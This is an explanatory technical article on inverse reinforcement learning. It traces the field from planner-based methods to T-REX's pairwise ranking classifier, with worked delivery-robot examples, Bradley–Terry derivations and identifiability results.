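# Inverse reinforcement learning by classifying ranked pairs of trajectories

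## Inverse reinforcement learning and why it needs a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from someone's behaviour, the reward function that the behaviour serves. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Often, though, the engineer cannot write the reward function down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, lane changes and more. Demonstrating this trade-off is easier than specifying it by hand, which neither researcher believed they could do, though both could drive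 competently.

Standard IRL methods start with an estimate of the reward, work out how an agent would behave under it, compare that with the observed behaviour, and revise the estimate. Working out the agent's behaviour is a planning problem, often a hard one, and it must be solved again after each revision. Another family of methods starts from examples of behaviour that someone has ranked from worse to better. These methods can get the reward from a binary classifier trained to predict which of two examples ranks higher, so no planning is needed until the reward has been learned.

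### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

A robot can carry a parcel from a depot to a front door along three squares of pavement or across one square of lawn. It gets a reward of −1 for each pavement square, −4 for the lawn square because its wheels tear up the grass, and 10 for reaching the door. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, which is 7 for the pavement and 6 for the lawn.

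Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the pavement trip is worth about 4.1 and the lawn trip 4.5, so the pavement, which is the better route without discounting, becomes the worse one. Which behaviour is best therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A planner is any procedure, including reinforcement learning, that finds a good policy for a given reward. The textbook planner repeatedly updates the value of every state to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values converge.

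### The problem and its degenerate solution

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as that of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer may have the whole policy or only a finite set of trajectories. Their first step was to characterise every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition for a finite set of states. For every action *a*,

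$$(P_a - P_\pi)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \le 0$$

Here *R* is the list of rewards, one per state, *P*<sub>π</sub> is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and *P*<sub>a</sub> is the same table if the agent took action *a* in every state. Multiplying the inverse matrix by *R* gives the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. So the condition requires that no other action lead, on average, to more valuable states than the observed action does.

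If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A robot that delivers the parcel and a robot that never leaves the depot both earn the maximum possible return, which is zero. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms. Among the rewards that fit, they preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, which a linear program can find. This preference is a heuristic, since the all-zero reward fits the demonstrations just as well.

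### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty by trying to match the expert's performance without recovering its reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, which for the robot might be "on the pavement", "on the lawn" and "at the door". A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected return also lies within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights.

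Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, which starts with an arbitrary one. Each round looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If the margin is no more than ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it runs reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and begins another round. Abbeel and Ng proved that with *k* features the number of rounds grows no faster than

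$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

This bounds the number of rounds, and every round but the last requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. They plotted convergence over about thirty rounds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where they could solve the whole grid exactly each time.

### The maximum-entropy gradient

Feature matching leaves a gap of its own, since many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, filled it with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one least committed to anything beyond the match. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

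$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta^\top f_{\zeta'})$$

where ζ is a trajectory, *f*<sub>ζ</sub> its feature counts, θ the reward weights, and *Z* a sum over every possible trajectory that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

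Fitting the reward means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The log-probability of one demonstration is θ·*f* − log *Z*(θ). The derivative of θ·*f* is just the demonstration's feature counts. The derivative of log *Z* is the average of the feature counts over all trajectories, weighted by their current probabilities. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

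or, in words, the demonstrator's feature counts minus the counts to expect from an agent that acts on the current reward.

Suppose the robot's owner demonstrates ten deliveries, nine by the pavement and one across the lawn, and that these are the only two routes. The demonstrator's average counts are 2.7 pavement squares and 0.1 lawn squares, and they never change. With all weights at zero the model gives each route probability one half, so the expected counts are 1.5 and 0.5. The gradient is therefore +1.2 for pavement and −0.4 for lawn. A step of half that size sets the weights to 0.6 and −0.2, the pavement route's probability rises to 0.88, and the expected counts become 2.64 and 0.12. The old expected counts are now useless, and the next update has to wait for new ones. (The weight on reaching the door never moves at all, because both routes get there.)

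With two routes anyone can do this sum by hand. On a real map the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them with a two-pass calculation. A backward pass starts from the possible final states and adds up, for each state and action, the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow. Those totals give action probabilities, and a forward pass pushes the starting position through them to get the expected number of visits to each state. The backward pass is a planner. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes its modern form as

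$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big]$$

which is the textbook planning equation with a smooth stand-in for the maximum over actions. Kang also proves that, with suitable scaling, economists' models of dynamic discrete choice, which infer people's preferences from their decisions over time, obey the same equations. The economists inherited the same burden. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it in their survey of the two fields, inference in both requires repeated solutions of the decision process.

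### What the inner loop costs

How much this matters depends on the problem. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward to the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 states, though they saved time by considering only a smaller class of reasonably good paths. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger model of route preferences, with 360 million parameters, which a team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Methods that need a planner can therefore work at large scale, but planning is unusually easy on a road network because the map is known and each junction has only a few exits. Even there, each destination requires a separate planning problem, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, list having to solve these problems repeatedly among the main limitations of such models.

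Planning takes more computation in other problems. According to Rawat and Rust, when the process has no special structure to exploit, the computation in one sweep of the textbook planner is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each sweep only multiplies the remaining error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes about 230 sweeps to gain one decimal digit of accuracy. Continuous quantities also increase the number of states. A robot arm described by six such quantities, each divided into 100 steps, has a trillion states.

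For problems of that size the planner is usually deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error in a simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. If each run takes a thousand hours, a hundred revisions of the reward take a hundred thousand hours. Practitioners can reduce this by training the policy only briefly between revisions, but then the expected counts come from a policy that isn't fully trained on the current reward. Either way, the learner needs a simulator or the real environment before it can fit any reward.

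### When the demonstrator is mediocre

Maximum-entropy IRL would have a second weakness even if planning took no computation. Suppose the robot's owner is careless and cuts across the lawn nine times in ten. Under the example's true reward, those demonstrations earn 6.1 on average, while always taking the pavement would earn 7. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the demonstrations by giving the lawn route a higher reward than the pavement. At the optimum the feature counts match, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that the learner then performs exactly as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee is useful when the demonstrator is good, but here it fixes the robot's average score at 6.1. If the robot instead maximises the learned reward, it takes the lawn every time and scores 6.

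Occasional mistakes do less harm. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator took the lawn on one trip in ten, maximising the learned reward means taking the pavement every time, which is slightly better than the demonstrator did. IRL can average out rare mistakes, but it treats a habitual mistake as a preference. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual methods as looking for a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations. It mentions one earlier exception, a method by Syed and Schapire that provably outperforms the demonstrator. That method requires knowing in advance which features are good and which are bad, and it too solves the decision process repeatedly.

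They proposed looking instead for a reward that *explains* a ranking. If someone marks the careless owner's one pavement trip as better than each of the nine lawn trips, the larger number of lawn trips no longer matters, because every label ranks the pavement trip higher. A single strictly ordered pair also rules out the all-zero reward, since that reward gives every trajectory the same return.

### A model of the ranker

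People do not rank perfectly, so a method needs some assumption about how their choices depend on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *G*(A) and *G*(B) are the returns of two trajectories, the probability that the ranker prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

This gives the pavement trip, worth 7, a probability of 0.73 of being ranked above the lawn trip, worth 6, and a probability of 0.999 of being ranked above staying in the depot, which earns nothing. Under this model, the ranker therefore makes most errors when the two returns are close. The scale of the reward also determines how consistent the ranker is, so doubling every reward in the example raises the 0.73 to 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the model with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players'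 ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Their version leaves out the discount, which assumes that the ranker does not care when in a clip the good or bad things happen.

The formula has the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution. But its denominator sums over two trajectories, both in the data, whereas *Z* sums over every trajectory the agent could produce.

### From ranked robots to neural networks

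Learning a reward from comparisons is almost as old as IRL. Freire da Silva, Lima and colleagues (2006) proposed a variant in which an evaluator's relative judgements of different behaviours replace demonstrations. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, developed an iterative method for robots that had no simulator. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a learning-to-rank algorithm fits an estimate of the return, and a random search guided by that estimate produces the next candidate. The estimate was linear in the share of time the robot spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings, with the clusters formed automatically. The fitting penalised any pair in which the better policy failed to outscore the worse by a fixed margin. The expert only had to judge which of two attempts came closer, without knowing how to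 do the task. The researchers aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, brought preferences into IRL. Their dialogues had ratings, which existing IRL could not use because it treated all training sequences as equally appropriate. They turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and fitted a reward that reproduced the order. But their procedure scored each dialogue by the estimated long-run value of its actions, so it still had to recompute those values whenever the reward changed. Ranked data removes the need for a planner only if the score can be computed directly from the trajectory, as a sum of rewards can.

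Christiano and colleagues used such a sum, with a neural network in place of hand-made features. They asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long, whereas Akrour's group had earlier asked for judgements of whole trajectories. With short clips, Christiano's team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort, enough to train simulated robots and Atari players. They still trained the policy and the reward together, sending new clips to the raters as the policy improved. Brown and colleagues instead fitted the reward to a fixed set of ranked trajectories, without interacting with the environment, and then had a single reinforcement learning problem to solve.

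## How ranked pairs turn reward inference into binary classification

Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), a method by Brown and colleagues, takes a list of trajectories ordered from worst to best and returns a neural network that gives a reward to each state. The network learns as part of a classifier that predicts which of two trajectories ranks higher.

### From a ranking to a loss

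Let *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) be the reward that a network with parameters θ gives to state *s*. T-REX scores a trajectory τ by adding up these rewards:

$$J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r_\theta(s)$$

If τ⁺ ranks above τ⁻, the difference between their scores is the classifier's logit, which is the number that the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns into a probability:

$$P_\theta(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\big(J_\theta(\tau^+) - J_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

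This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the learned reward in place of the true one. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Over all ranked pairs it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau^- \prec \tau^+} \log \sigma\big(J_\theta(\tau^+) - J_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two trajectories have equal scores, 0.05 when the better trajectory's score is 3 higher, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower. The loss contains no policy or transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues write that, given rankings, "reward learning becomes a binary classification problem".

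The classifier must give each state a number, add up the numbers for each trajectory and compare the totals to predict the label. Its parameters therefore define a reward function, and the comparison step is no longer needed after training. A classifier without this restriction could use any rule that worked to predict the label from the two trajectories, and nobody could extract a reward from it.

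### Why the planner disappears

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. In both cases, a person chooses each option in a set with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they pick options with higher reward. The set contains two trajectories for a comparison and, implicitly, every trajectory the person could have produced for a demonstration.

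Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make the same link to maximum-entropy IRL, whose gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the counts to expect over all possible trajectories. That expectation is the part that needs a planner. For a linear reward with weights *w* and summed features *f*(τ), a ranked pair contributes a gradient of the same kind, with *p* the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

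$$\nabla \log p = f(\tau^+) - \big[\,p\, f(\tau^+) + (1-p)\, f(\tau^-)\big] = (1-p)\big(f(\tau^+) - f(\tau^-)\big)$$

Here the expectation is only an average of two trajectories that are already in the data. (The delivery robot's map had only two routes, so there the two calculations would have coincided.)

The larger denominator does carry information, because a demonstration is evidence against everything the demonstrator could have done instead, whereas a comparison is evidence against only one alternative. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If two paths both end at the goal and a person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the comparison shows that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path also favours the goal, because some of the paths not taken would have missed it. But while both options in a comparison are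 known, learning from a demonstration requires guessing which alternatives the demonstrator was considering, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

### A linear reward gives logistic regression

For a linear reward, the score difference is *w*·*d*, where *d* = *f*(τ⁺) − *f*(τ⁻) is the difference in summed features. The loss and its gradient become

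$$L(w) = \sum_{d} \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot d}\big), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\sum_{d} \big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\, d$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept because neither position in the pair has an advantage. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same equivalence for the general model. The loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each pair moves the weights in the direction of its feature difference, in proportion to 1 − σ, which shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct ranking rises. With a neural network, the gradient of the summed reward replaces the feature sums and the loss is no longer convex, but the factor 1 − σ stays the same.

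The linear version is still in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a linear reward to medical records by pairing every trajectory from a patient who did well with every trajectory from a patient who went into shock or deteriorated towards it.

Suppose a robot's trajectories are described by two features, units of progress and number of collisions, and someone ranks trajectory A = (2, 3) worst, B = (3, 1) in the middle and C = (5, 2) best. With both weights at zero, the model gives each trajectory in a pair a probability of one half of being the better one. The gradient of the loss is minus half the sum of the three feature differences (better minus worse), or (−3, 1), so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 changes the weights to (0.3, −0.1).

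| Pair | Feature difference | Loss at (0, 0) | Logit at (0.3, −0.1) | Loss at (0.3, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | (1, −2) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| C over A | (3, −1) | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| C over B | (2, 1) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Sum | (6, −2) | 2.079 | | 1.261 |

One step cuts the summed loss from 2.08 to 1.26 and puts all three pairs in the right order. Progress now has a positive weight and collisions a negative one, even though C was ranked above B and has more collisions. That pair raises the collision weight, but the other two lower it by more. A second step brings the weights to about (0.49, −0.16) and the loss to 0.90. Neither step requires knowing what the robot would do under the current weights.

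### Why the weights need a limit

No finite weights minimize the loss in this example. The loss is 0.013 at weights (3, −1) and 0.0001 at (6, −2). If some weights order every pair correctly, doubling them doubles every logit and lowers the loss further. Statisticians call such data separable. A ranking by a known score contains no contradictions, so a flexible enough network can usually separate the pairs.

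The size of the weights can be meaningless even when their direction is sensible. At (3, −1), the model gives a 99.3 per cent probability that B should rank above A, based on one comparison. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights or caps them. The weights in the example settle at about (1.72, −0.57) with a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of *w*, and at about (0.81, −0.27) with a penalty ten times stronger. Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector in their proofs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to the trajectories of software agents, uses a squared penalty.

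Regularisation cannot supply information that the ranking lacks. As Jeon and colleagues note, each comparison cuts the space of linear rewards in half. In the example, the three cuts leave all rewards with a positive progress weight and a collision weight between −2 and +½ times the progress weight. The weights (1, 0.4), which *reward* collisions, therefore rank all three trajectories correctly. Gradient descent from zero happens to avoid these weights, but the labels do not rule them out. Brown and colleagues credit their many pairwise constraints with a "powerful regularizing effect". More comparisons narrow the range of directions the weight vector can take, but they do not limit its size as long as they agree with one another.

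A cap can also lead to a bad policy when the set of comparisons is uneven. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case with three actions, of which only the first has any true reward. Their version of the estimator requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator always takes action 1. Two others take action 2 nearly always, say 95 per cent of the time, and action 1 otherwise. The fourth always takes action 3, and the data correctly rank each of the other three above it. Because two of these comparisons favour action 2 and one favours action 1, the fit assigns all the reward to action 2, and the resulting policy gets no true reward.

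Every label in that dataset is correct, so noise does not explain the result. But the construction leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the two mediocre ones, which a full ranking would include. Adding them moves the whole budget to action 1. The counterexample therefore shows a problem with scattered and repeated pairs more than with complete rankings. Kim and colleagues also observe that ranking methods need strict preferences, which are missing when two demonstrators are equally good at different tasks.

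### The full T-REX procedure

A ranking of *n* trajectories contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 12 demonstrations Brown and colleagues used for each Atari game gave them 66 pairs. That is very little data for a network that takes raw images as input. T-REX gets more data by cutting segments from the trajectories and giving each pair of segments the label of the trajectories they came from. Two trajectories of 1,000 steps each contain 951 segments of length 50, so one comparison can supply about 900,000 labelled pairs. For simulated robots, the researchers drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments. For most of the Atari games, they drew 6,000 pairs of segments between 50 and 100 observations long, and they masked the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

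On Atari, Brown and colleagues also restricted where the segments could start. They drew a random segment from the worse trajectory, then one of equal length from the better trajectory, starting no earlier than the first. This worked better than choosing both starting points freely. They suggest this is because the rule never compares a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. The rule also adds an assumption that later parts of a trajectory are better, which the ranking doesn't contain. If later frames look different from early ones, the network can lower its loss by rewarding lateness. This is harmless in a game where surviving means progress, but misleading in a task that the agent should finish quickly.

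For the robots, they trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. The loss barely controls the scale of each network's output, so without this division the network with the largest outputs would dominate the average. On Atari, they passed the predicted reward through a sigmoid (the logistic function again), which maps each reward to between 0 and 1. Unlike division by a constant, a sigmoid can change which of two trajectories has the higher total reward. For example, a trajectory with rewards 6 and 0 has a higher total than one with rewards 2 and 2, but after the sigmoid its total is lower, at 1.50 compared with 1.76. The Atari policy therefore optimises something slightly different from what the classifier learned.

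The last step is to run reinforcement learning once on the finished reward. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 50 million frames on each Atari game, and the resulting policies usually outscored the demonstrations. T-REX therefore still needs a planner, but only after it has learned the reward. Later systems keep this order of steps but change the planner. *TROFI* (2025) reuses the loss and the segment sampling for offline learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, and *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) does much the same for business software agents.

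A standard IRL loop trains a policy on the current reward, then uses the policy's behavior to correct that reward. T-REX runs the planner only once, after fixing the reward, so it can't correct errors that the policy exploits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the agent may reach states absent from the demonstrations, where the reward is untested. Its method keeps updating the scoring model with data from the agent's training, which restores some of the loop that T-REX removed.

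### What the fit assumes, and what breaks it

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and labels are independent. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. T-REX makes further assumptions because it splits the score into per-state rewards and the trajectories into segments.

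**The reward adds up over observed states.** Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants it to ring the doorbell exactly once. Ranking one ring above none requires a positive reward for ringing, but ranking one ring above two requires a negative reward. No additive reward on the state "ringing" fits both labels, however much data there is. Including the number of rings so far in the state would solve the problem, but someone has to know that the number matters. The T-REX network also takes only states as input, not actions. Two gaits may pass through similar positions with very different motor effort, and the team added the usual effort penalty by hand for its simulated robots.

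**Rankings follow the return.** People may judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it ends, as well as by the rewards within it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) models a ranker who adds the rewards in a segment to the long-run value of its final state. The paper proves that the standard loss recovers that value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward if the data compare single moves from a common starting state and the comparisons link all the states.

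Their example has a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward. The stepping stone leads to the goal, and the goal sends the agent back to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave. A ranker values the stepping stone for where it leads, so the learned reward is high there. The agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely, and the best policy under the learned reward does so, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Longer segments weaken the effect, and the learned reward is then a mixture of reward and value. Under the regret preference model, by contrast, people favour the segment that departs less from optimal decisions.

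The Bradley–Terry model assumes that noise is logistic with a constant scale, so a ranker's error rate depends only on the difference in return and the scale of the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this to simulate a ranker, rescaling the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9. But real people's attention varies between comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have returns of 5, 4 and 0. A ranker compares B and C carefully and picks B 98 per cent of the time, as the model predicts, but skims the other two pairs and picks A only 62 per cent of the time in each. Although she favours the better trajectory in every pair, with equal numbers of comparisons the fitted scores are about 1.3 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, so the best trajectory comes second.

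*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses reversals of this kind and gives a test for them. Scores can reproduce a ranker's choices exactly only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 4. The test doesn't detect a steady bias, such as a liking for concise answers, so the bias ends up in the reward.

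*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that accurate probabilities matter less than they seem to, because a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. This is convincing when the task is to pick the best of several finished outputs, but when outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. Under the weights (3, −1), the trajectories A, B and C in the worked example score 3, 8 and 13, so a robot would be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Under (1, 0.4), they score 3.2, 3.4 and 5.8, which is the same order, but the robot would prefer the even chance of A or C.

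Some preferences cannot be represented by any consistent set of scores. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. For twelve trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model computes all 66 pairwise probabilities from 11 free numbers. Cycles like rock, paper, scissors can occur in pairwise labels that were collected separately, but not in a single ranked list.

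The classification loss treats labels as independent, but the 66 pairs from a ranking of 12 trajectories are not 66 separate judgements. If the ranker puts the worst trajectory at the top by mistake, 11 labels are wrong at once, and the loss counts each as separate evidence. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the pairs from a ranking still converges on the right weights when the ranking follows the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. This uses the data less efficiently than fitting the whole ranking. Labels from the same person are also related, because someone who dislikes jerky movement will dislike it in every clip. Fang and colleagues mention another condition, that the choice of which items to compare must not depend on how good they are.

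**Each segment inherits the label of its whole trajectory.** If a good game begins badly, T-REX will label its clumsy opening as better than competent play from a game that was eventually lost. Suppose one agent earns 1.1 per step on average and another earns 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent steps. The better agent comes out ahead about 99 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps, but only 69 per cent of the time over 50 steps, so nearly a third of the segment labels are wrong. Brown and colleagues accept this noise in order to have enough examples. The contradictory labels also keep the weights of a simple model from growing without limit. In the driving game Enduro the labels were too noisy, and training on short segments gave a policy that scored no points. For that game they instead compared 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

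### Margins in place of probabilities

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses a classifier that doesn't produce probabilities. It fits a linear reward to ranked demonstrators by pushing the ranks as far apart as possible. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, had it rejected, and posted it in 2019 after Brown asked how to cite it. The bad actions an expert avoids can differ in reward without affecting the expert's behaviour. If an expert always takes the best of three actions, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others explains the expert's behaviour, even if one of the other two is mildly bad and the second is disastrous. Ranked non-experts reveal the difference because they do take those actions.

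Each demonstrator has a vector of feature expectations μ, and demonstrators fall into *k* ranks. Between each rank *r* and the next, the method places a lower threshold *a*<sub>r</sub> and an upper threshold *b*<sub>r</sub>, and it solves

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1} \; \sum_{r=1}^{k-1} (b_r - a_r) \; - \; C \sum (\text{slack})$$

Demonstrators in rank *r* should score at most *a*<sub>r</sub>, those in the next rank should score at least *b*<sub>r</sub>, and the thresholds must be in order. Slack measures how far a demonstrator falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and *C* sets how heavily that slack is penalised. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. As in T-REX, fitting the reward does not require solving a decision process.

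On the three trajectories of the worked example, with *C* = 1 as in the paper's experiments, the margin method gives *w* = (0.95, −0.32). This is the same direction as the logistic fit, but the cap on *w* gives it a definite length even when the data are separable. With one trajectory in each rank, the margins add up to the gap between the best and the worst, so B does not affect the answer, whereas the logistic loss uses all three pairs. The margin method has no model of how often a ranker errs. It penalizes misplaced demonstrators and trades that penalty off against wider margins. Castro and colleagues suggest using large slack values to find unreliable rankings and remove them.

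They tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid, where its policies did at least 20 per cent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and on the GPS records of taxi drivers in Hangzhou. They ranked the drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger and took ten from each of three ranks. The road network had 2,203 segments with two directions each, which meant 4,406 weights. This made the optimization problem too large for their machines, so they divided the city into areas with at most 130 weights each and solved each area separately. The pairwise loss avoids this problem because it needs only a gradient, so Brown and colleagues could replace the table of weights with a neural network.

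## Proofs of what rankings can and cannot reveal about the reward

A neural network flexible enough to replace a table of 4,406 weights can usually fit one ranking with many different reward functions. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward. If two reward functions give every possible label the same probability, neither more data nor a better classifier can distinguish them.

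*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains after learning from comparisons or demonstrations. Reward functions that would generate exactly the same data form a group, and even with unlimited data, a learner can end up with any reward in the true one's group. This is harmless if the goal is only to find an optimal policy and every reward in the group has the same optimal policies. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor below 1, and rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. They also assume that the learner's model of the ranker or demonstrator is exactly right.

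### Potential shaping

Much of the remaining ambiguity has the same form. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, with zero for any state that ends the trajectory. Potential shaping changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s′* is the next state. Take the delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9, and let the lawn have a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Driving onto the lawn used to earn −4 and now earns −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. Driving from the lawn to the door used to earn 10 and now earns 5. The new reward seems to encourage driving on grass, but the robot pays the bonus back when it leaves. If the first reward counts in full, the lawn trip's discounted return was −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and with the new reward it is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 again. (The earlier figure of 4.5 discounted the first reward by one step as well.)

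Over any segment of *n* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, and the return changes by γ<sup>n</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). Over a complete trajectory, the first term also disappears. If the trajectory ends, its final state has zero potential, and if it never ends, discounting shrinks the term to zero. The remaining change, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Potential shaping therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

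### What noisy comparisons determine

Suppose a ranker follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares every possible pair of segments many times. Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice frequencies then fix the reward of every transition that can happen. The proof compares a single step with a segment that has no steps at all, whose return is zero. If the ranker prefers the single step with probability *p*, then

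$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β measures how reliably the ranker picks the higher return. With β = 1, a step that the ranker prefers to nothing 73 per cent of the time has a reward of 1. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, but the scale makes no difference to which policy is best.

These comparisons distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions. The true reward gives −1 for the pavement and −4 for the lawn, so someone who sees only the first step of each delivery will usually prefer the pavement. Under the shaped reward, the lawn step earns 0.5, so the same person would usually prefer the lawn.

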